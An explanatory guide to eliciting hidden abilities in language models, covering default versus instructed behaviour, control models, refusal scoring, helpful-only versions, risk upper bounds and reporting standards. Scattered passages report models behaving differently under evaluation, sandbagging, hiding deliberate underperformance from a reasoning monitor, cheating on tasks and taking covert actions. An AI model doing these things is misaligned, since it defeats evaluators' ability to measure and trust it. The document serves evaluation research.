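To measure default behavior, the evaluator sends requests as users would write them, with the product's normal system prompt, tools and sampling settings. The prompts should not look like a test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that models may behave differently when the input suggests an evaluation.

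The next step is to repeat the test with an instruction that leaves the decision to the model, such as "If the request lacks a detail you need, ask for it. Otherwise, answer." Half the examples in the prompt should be ambiguous requests and half should be clear ones. A prefill can also leave the choice open, for instance by starting the reply with "First, does this request contain everything I need?"

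An evaluator who tries twenty prompts and reports the best one's score on the same requests used to choose it will overstate the ability, because some of that prompt's lead will be luck. The guidance recommends three separate sets of data: a handful of items to explore, a tuning set for choosing prompts and settings, and an evaluation set used only for the final result. Its rule of thumb is to put 70–80% of the items in the tuning set and 20–30% in the evaluation set.

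Splitting the 600 requests that way would leave only 60 to 90 ambiguous ones for the final test. It is better to keep all 600 for the final test and write separate requests for choosing prompts and training the model. METR's guidelines also include checking for overfitting by seeing whether the score on the tuning items is much higher than the final score.

### Checkpoints, demonstrations and a control

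Testing earlier checkpoints helps show when the problem began. Suppose the version from just before preference tuning asks for clarification on about 35% of the ambiguous requests by default and 70% when instructed, while the finished model does so on about 4% by default and 71% when instructed. The gap has grown from 35 to 67 points, almost entirely because the default rate fell. If the earlier version had also asked only 4% of the time by default, preference tuning would not have caused the failure.

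The evaluator then fine-tunes the model on 16 demonstrations, half of them questions and half direct answers, and tests it without any special prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues got the best results from small sets of demonstrations by training on them many times. They also needed a few hundred examples to unlock multiple-choice answers, so a failure with 16 would not prove that the ability is absent. Repeating the test with 64, 256 and 1,000 demonstrations would show whether the model improves with only a few or needs many.

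The control model gets the same 16 demonstrations and the same settings. It should be able to hold a simple conversation but unable to tell when a question is needed. A much smaller model may be a poor control, because it might be slow to learn anything. One check is whether 16 demonstrations can teach it an easy new habit, such as ending each reply with a set phrase.

### Two worked cases

The figures below are the share of requests on which the model asks a question. In both cases, the finished model does so by default on about 4% of the ambiguous requests.

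| Condition | Case A, ambiguous | Case A, clear | Case B, ambiguous | Case B, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Instruction | 71% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| After 16 demonstrations | 83% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Control model after the same 16 | 12% | 11% | Not run | Not run |
| After 5,000 demonstrations | Not run | Not run | 80% | 5% |

Case A is good evidence of an ability that is present but not selected. The instruction contains no questions and does not identify which requests are ambiguous, yet the model asks a question in response to 71% of the ambiguous requests and only 8% of the clear ones. The default gap on ambiguous requests is 67 points.

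The demonstrations support the same conclusion. After training on sixteen of them, the control model asked for clarification somewhat more often, but nearly as often on clear requests as on ambiguous ones, so the examples were not enough to teach it when to ask. The tested model got most requests right after the same training.

If the instructed model had also asked a question in response to 68% of the clear requests, the difference between the two rates would have been 3 points, the same as by default. The test would then show that the model could write questions when instructed, but not that it could distinguish requests that need a question from those that don't.

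In Case B, neither the instruction nor the 16 demonstrations made the model any better at telling the requests apart. The difference between the two rates stayed at 2 or 3 points until the model had trained on the 5,000 demonstrations, which most likely taught it most of the skill. An evaluator who compared only the default with the final 80% would see nearly the same improvement as in Case A.

Case B does not prove that the ability was absent, because another prompt might have worked or the ability might have been unusually hard to reach. Using excess description length to measure how much information the model absorbed during training would help to determine whether the ability was absent. Giving the 5,000 demonstrations to a control model would also help. If the control also reached 80%, that would show the training is enough to teach the skill from scratch.

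### How much the sample can show

If a model never asks in 300 independent tries, its true rate of asking could still be just under 1%, at 95% confidence. With 60 tries, the upper limit rises to about 5%, which is higher than the default rate in either case.

The same caution applies to small differences. These are 95% intervals for some of the rates on ambiguous requests:

| Observed rate | Requests with a question, out of 300 | Plausible true rate |
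|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12 | 2.3–6.9% |
| 6% | 18 | 3.8–9.3% |
| 9% | 27 | 6.3–12.8% |
| 71% | 213 | 65.6–75.8% |

The rise from 4% to 6% in Case B could easily be chance. The rise from 4% to 9% is probably real, but the model also asked more often about clear requests, so this rise reflects a greater tendency to ask in general.

These intervals assume 300 different requests. Sending 30 requests ten times each also gives 300 answers but shows much less about how the model handles new requests, because ten answers to the same request tend to be alike. Some statistical models can separate the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers. NIST, the US standards agency, tested a family of these models on benchmark results from 22 language models and found that in many cases the statistical models measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

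### Reading the pattern

In this table, "high" means that the model asks about most ambiguous requests and few clear ones.

| Default | Best prompt | A few demonstrations | Control after the same training | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | High | Low | The ability is present but not selected (Case A) |
| Low | Low | High | Low | The ability is probably present, but the prompts tried do not bring it out |
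| Low | Low | High | High | The demonstrations can teach the ability, so nobody can tell whether it was there before |
| Low | Low | Low, but high after thousands | Any | The training taught most of the ability (Case B) |
| Low | High | Low | Any | The ability is present, but the fine-tuning failed |
| Low | Asks about everything | Any | Any | The model can write questions, but the prompt gives no evidence that it knows when to ask |
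| Low | Low | Low, even after thousands | Low | The ability is missing or the training method does not work |

To distinguish between the two possibilities in the last row, the evaluator can try the method on a model known to have the ability, such as a password-locked one. METR's guidelines similarly recommend running the whole procedure on a familiar model to see whether the score is reasonable.

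The guidelines also describe signs that a failure comes from habit rather than a lack of ability: an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it, it happens repeatedly, and it mostly goes in the same direction. Always guessing the destination fits these signs. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the types of failure are distinct.

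### Scores that miss the failure

A single benchmark score can hide a model's failure to ask clarifying questions, because few benchmarks contain many requests that need one. If 20 of 1,000 items are ambiguous, a model that never asks can still score 98%. Standard benchmarks can miss other changes, such as the loss of multilingual robustness that Thede and colleagues found after legal training.

A score also depends on the test conditions. According to the ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99% with another. *GPT-6 Astra*, an article by noze, attributes the gap to the harness, since the model was the same. Someone who saw only the 63% would have underestimated what the model could do.

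Preference win rates can also hide failures in rare situations. Suppose judges compare a new model with an old one on 1,000 prompts, and the new model loses on all 20 ambiguous ones because it has stopped asking clarifying questions. If it wins 55% of the other 980, its overall win rate is 53.9%, which looks like an improvement. Judges who see only one turn might not count those 20 as losses.

The margin that DPO increases during training can be misleading because it compares only two fixed responses. Suppose training raises the log-probability of one clarifying question from −15 to −14 and lowers that of one itinerary from −300 to −330. The margin grows by 31, and with β = 0.1 the loss on the pair falls from 0.693 to 0.044. But the probability of that exact question is still below one in a million, and the model can still write other itineraries.

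### How evaluators elicit abilities now

Most current elicitation work looks for dangerous abilities, so it concentrates on defaults that could make a model seem safer than it is. The International Network's guidance describes the aim as finding capabilities that a model "possesses but does not display under default settings". It excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it covers the elicited performance needed to measure a default gap, but not the default behavior.

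The UK AI Security Institute runs elicitation experiments in areas such as cyber attacks and criminal misuse. Its methods include better prompts, software tools, choosing the best of several responses, and having copies of a model criticise each other's work. Its protocol includes a baseline, a pilot study, and records of both failed and successful methods. The Institute cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would.

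METR relies on access that ordinary users do not have. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" (helpful-only) version without the usual refusals, the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up its coding harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

Even with this access, METR could not settle on one result. Its main measure is how long a task would take a human if the model completes such tasks half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated about 11.3 hours when it counted attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR also thinks prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats.

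METR checked whether GPT-5's measured abilities were misleadingly low by using an AI system to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. It also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and reported that the answers made it more confident in the results (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 as another done in partnership with the model's developer.

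### Testing models without refusals

AI developers handle refusals more systematically than any other form of unused ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents the model's safety tests, reports a score of 63.33% on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. The model declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted those responses as correct, the score rose to 90.00%, above its 80% warning threshold.

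If the figures come from one pass through the test, the model answered 38 questions correctly and declined 16. The result then depends a great deal on what the evaluator assumes about those 16:

| Treatment of the 16 declined questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 63% |
| Assume the model would have guessed among four options | 70% |
| Leave them out | 86% |
| Count them as correct | 90% |

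OpenAI's method gives a cautious upper estimate for this test, which makes sense when the danger is underrating a model, but it does not show that the model knew the answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested the model, left refused questions out when it calculated accuracy. This could also mislead if those questions were harder or easier than the rest.

A helpful-only version can show what the model would have answered if it had not refused. OpenAI tested one alongside the released model on abilities that might help experts design new biological threats. The helpful-only version did slightly better at predicting which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells (0.45 against 0.42), but worse at predicting how mutations affect a protein (0.35 against 0.40). Removing refusals therefore does not guarantee the best performance. OpenAI reported the higher score for the protein test.

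Anthropic also tests helpful-only versions of its models. When it tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign, the fully trained model refused, so its results could not show what it was able to do. Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed to run such a campaign by itself. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of another check, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6, looking for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and unhelpful answers.

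Results from a helpful-only version do not show how the released model behaves by default. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports covert actions in 2.46% of test runs with GPT-5 and 28.36% with its helpful-only version. A helpful-only version also might not reveal every unused ability. For example, it may still guess the destination of every trip, even though its developer has dealt with refusals.

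### When elicitation sets a limit on risk

A successful test shows the minimum that a model can do. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because better prompts, longer runs or further training might bring out more ability. To claim that a model is safe, a developer needs an upper bound, a level of ability that the model will not exceed in use. Redwood Research describes what would justify such a bound.

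In Redwood's account, the developer picks a measure of risk, such as the number of security holes a model inserts into company code each month. The developer then builds a similar test task, elicits the model's best performance on it, and uses the result to estimate how high the risk could be in practice. The estimate has to account for people who try to get more out of the model and for the chance that the model behaves differently once in use.

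When the concern is that people will draw out the ability, the developer can compare its own testers with likely attackers. A team of 100 full-time testers probably has more labour and skill than the few individuals who might misuse the model. This comparison fails if the model's weights are public, because no team can match everything that other researchers may later invent. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve.

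It is harder to bound how much the model's own behaviour lowers its performance. A developer can prompt a helpful-only version of the model and list the habits that might still lower its performance. The developer then argues that helpful-only training would have removed most of these habits and gives separate reasons why the rest are unlikely. Redwood expects this to work for habits that appear widely during training, such as reluctance to do harmful tasks, but not for a model that underperforms only on a few strategically important tests.

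The other option is to fine-tune the model on the ability itself. This supports an upper bound if any habit that lowers the test score also appears in the training examples, the training penalises that habit, and the penalty removes it.

Preference tuning can undermine the argument based on helpful-only training even when no model is underperforming on purpose. Failing to ask is a widespread habit, so it would appear throughout that training. But if the reward comes from the same single-turn judgements, nothing penalises the habit and it will persist. The developer has to show both that the missing behaviour was relevant to the training tasks and that the training signal favours it.

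Redwood describes several ways in which fine-tuning can fall short:

- **Too few examples.** If a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, a habit that affects only one of the other five will survive.
- **Imitating people.** Models may do best with methods that people would not demonstrate. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did.
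- **Abilities that training cannot reach.** A model might learn over a month of use in a way that nobody can reproduce in a short training run.
- **Artificial practice cases.** Researchers can test elicitation on models with deliberately hidden abilities, but only up to a level of performance that they have already seen.

Redwood's essay also relied on the view that models could not yet underperform in a carefully targeted way. More recent evidence weakens that view. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong. This shows that the model can hide underperformance when told to, but not whether it would do so without instructions.

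The two worked cases show why a bound must specify what access a user has. If the behaviour were dangerous, anyone who could write a prompt could get it from the model in Case A, and the 4% default would offer little protection. In Case B, a user with only a chat window would probably get very little, but someone with the weights and 5,000 good examples could reach 80%. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their definition of a possessed capability covers what prompts can bring out, but not what a user could easily add by fine-tuning.

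### What a report should disclose

Readers can check these conclusions only if they know how the evaluator got them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which compared three model reports from spring 2025 with a reporting standard, found that none gave a well-developed list of elicitation conditions. For a test of an unused ability, a report should include:

- the definition of success, with sample requests of both types and the rules for scoring them
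- the exact model version, its provider, the system prompt, the tools, the sampling settings and the amount of reasoning allowed
- whether safeguards were on, and whether the evaluator counted refusals as wrong, left them out or counted them as correct
- every prompt and method tried, including those that failed, and which requests the evaluator used to choose among them
- the number and source of the demonstrations, the training settings, and the control model's scores before and after training
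- raw counts on ambiguous and clear requests, the number of samples per request, and the uncertainty in each rate

If a language model did the scoring, evaluators should also report how often it agreed with human judges on a sample of the answers. They can make selective reporting harder by publishing their plan before they see any results. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance.

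Outside evaluators should state what access they had and what control the developer had over publication. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute said in its contribution to the GPT-6 Astra system card that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis and that it had not finished testing the model as an agent.

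Under METR's 2024 guidelines, evaluators should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team would later test that declaration by trying to get a much better score.
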